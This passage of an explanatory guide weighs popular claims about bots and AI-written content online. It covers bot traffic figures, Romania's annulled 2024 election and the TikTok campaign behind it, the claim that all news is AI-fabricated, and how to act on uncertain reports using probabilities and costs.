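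Bots' share of internet traffic doesn't show how much of what people read online was written by bots. Genetic Literacy Project's *Reality check* (2026) repeats an estimate that 51% of internet activity is automated, which matches a figure for 2024 from Imperva, a firm that sells protection against bots. But traffic figures count requests for pages, and most requests have nothing to do with conversation. Suppose a search engine's software fetches all 600 pages of the Weirbridge newspaper's site every night, and 500 residents each read one page a day. Bots then make up about 55% of the traffic, even though no resident has read anything written by a bot.

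AI text has also grown, but its growth doesn't fit the theory's dates. In 2016 no known program could write page after page of convincing prose. The estimates by Visokay and colleagues also stay close to zero until late 2022, but they are weaker evidence because their method assumes that there was little AI text in the early years.

The fourth question is the most useful here. If there were no plan, AI text should appear wherever people want cheap writing, and the people publishing it should have unrelated or conflicting aims. A plan to deceive the public would presumably concentrate on the pages people trust and visit. Visokay and colleagues found AI text on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites, which include a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville, and on 11.6% of pages on the most connected sites. This pattern looks much more like small businesses saving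 money than a coordinated plan to deceive.

Governments do use fake accounts to covertly influence parts of the internet. China, for example, makes half a billion such posts a year. But the theory's supporters claim near-total control, which would require fierce competitors to work together. They mostly cite figures on how much content is produced, and many of those figures come from companies that sell defences against bots. Propagandists also benefit if people start to treat every opponent as a bot.

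Bots and AI-written text have almost certainly become much more common. It is not settled whether bots outnumber people in online conversation, and the answer probably differs from site to site. A single coordinated plan is very unlikely.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had trailed badly in most polls, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 23% of the vote. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the runoff. People have since cited the case as proof that AI, Russia or TikTok can decide a presidential election.

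The claim is about influence, mainly through TikTok. Most of the public evidence comes from intelligence documents that Romania's president declassified on 4 December. They describe about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 dated from 2016 and had been almost inactive until then. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending, but one user had paid $381,000 to people who promoted him.

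If Georgescu had simply become popular, many real fans would also have started posting in the last two weeks. But popularity alone doesn't explain why hundreds of old, dormant accounts became active at the same time or why someone made undeclared payments, so the accounts and payments do distinguish between the explanations.

The campaign's controller is harder to identify. The documents compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere but contained no proof that Russia had directed it. Romania's prosecutor general publicly blamed Russia in September 2025. The Romanian investigative outlet Snoop had already reported that a rival party, the National Liberals, paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. Several groups may have promoted him at once, some of them unintentionally.

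The evidence for AI's role is the weakest part of the story. The court's ruling mentioned the opaque use of AI in the campaign but didn't specify what the AI had done. Paid influencers and dormant accounts don't require AI. TikTok's ranking software probably spread the videos, but that would mean an outsider had exploited the feed. It doesn't show that anyone had taken control of it.

Nobody has measured the effect on votes. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the candidate in third place. For the campaign to have put him in the runoff, it would have had to win him about one in six of his votes, assuming the voters it won over would otherwise have stayed at home or backed minor candidates. That is possible, but the number of accounts and the money spent don't show whether it happened.

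Most of this evidence came from the intelligence services, although TikTok supplied some of the data on payments. The annulment gave the losing parties a second chance and let Georgescu claim the election was stolen. The Venice Commission, a European body of constitutional lawyers, warned in January 2025 that courts shouldn't annul elections based on classified intelligence alone, because outsiders can't check it.

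Someone almost certainly ran a coordinated, undeclared campaign for Georgescu, and Russian involvement is likely. It remains unsettled whether the campaign put him in the runoff. On the public evidence, AI-made content or AI-run accounts are unlikely to have decided the result.

### "Everything in today's news was fabricated by an AI"

This is a claim of total control, and its weak point is the word "everything", because one genuine story refutes it. A resident of Weirbridge who can leave the house could spend an hour like this:

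| Time | Check | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Compare this morning's forecast with the weather | Their own eyes |
| 15 minutes | Buy a printed newspaper and compare its main stories with those on the phone | A printer and a shop |
| 10 minutes | Listen to a bulletin on an ordinary radio, from a foreign station if possible | A broadcaster |
| 20 minutes | Walk to the site of a local story, such as a closed road, and talk to people there | Their own eyes and strangers |
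| 10 minutes | Phone a friend in another town, on a number they already had, and ask about a story there | The phone network and a friend |

Walking to the scene of a reported event is the best check, since the newspaper and the radio may both have copied the same news agency. Asking an AI assistant whether the news is real would add little, because it probably relies on the same sites.

Choosing the stories by rolling a die also helps, because nobody can prepare for the choice. Suppose the resident checks five local stories this way over several days and all five are true. If half of such stories were fabricated, this would happen only 3% of the time (0.5⁵). If a tenth were, it would happen 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A few checks can therefore refute the claim that every such story is fabricated and cast doubt on the claim that half are, but they can't rule out that a tenth are, and they don't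 test reports of a war on another continent.

The answers to the other questions don't support the claim. The only controller named is "an AI". Supporters usually point to one or two exposed fakes, often from the same viral post, but the news would contain some fakes on any ordinary day. If people believed the claim, those embarrassed by today's true stories would gain most, because they could dismiss all those stories at once.

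The claim is very unlikely before the resident walks out to check, and false by any everyday standard afterwards. A housebound resident can send a neighbour. The separate claim that an AI fabricated something in today's news is almost certainly true on most days.

### Acting without an answer

Some claims remain unsettled even after a reader checks them carefully. At nine in the evening, a Weirbridge resident gets a message saying that the pump has failed again and that the mayor is hiding it. The waterworks isn't answering the phone, and the newspaper has nothing about it.

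He can still hold a probability, say 20%, and would do well to write it down along with what would change it. A home test that finds contamination might raise it to 90%, and a clean result from a kit he chose himself might lower it to 2%. If he can't think of anything that would lower it, he is no longer basing his belief on evidence about the water.

Whether he should boil the water depends on the cost of being wrong as well as the probability of contamination. Suppose boiling costs him £1 in fuel and trouble, and drinking contaminated water would cost him £300 in lost work and misery. Boiling is worth it if the chance of contamination is above 1 in 300, so at 20% he should boil the water.

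The same 20% is far too low to justify telling the whole town that the mayor is lying. A false accusation would harm an innocent person and make the next true warning easier to ignore. Even if he is right, he loses little by waiting for a test result, as long as he warns his neighbours about the water in the meantime.

Courts draw a similar distinction. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) points out that accuracy scores for AI detectors often give every kind of error the same weight, although some errors can do far more harm than others. It cites the rule in Scottish criminal law that a crucial fact must be proved by evidence from at least two independent sources. The resident could likewise wait for a second source before accepting the accusation against the mayor, but boil his water after a single message.
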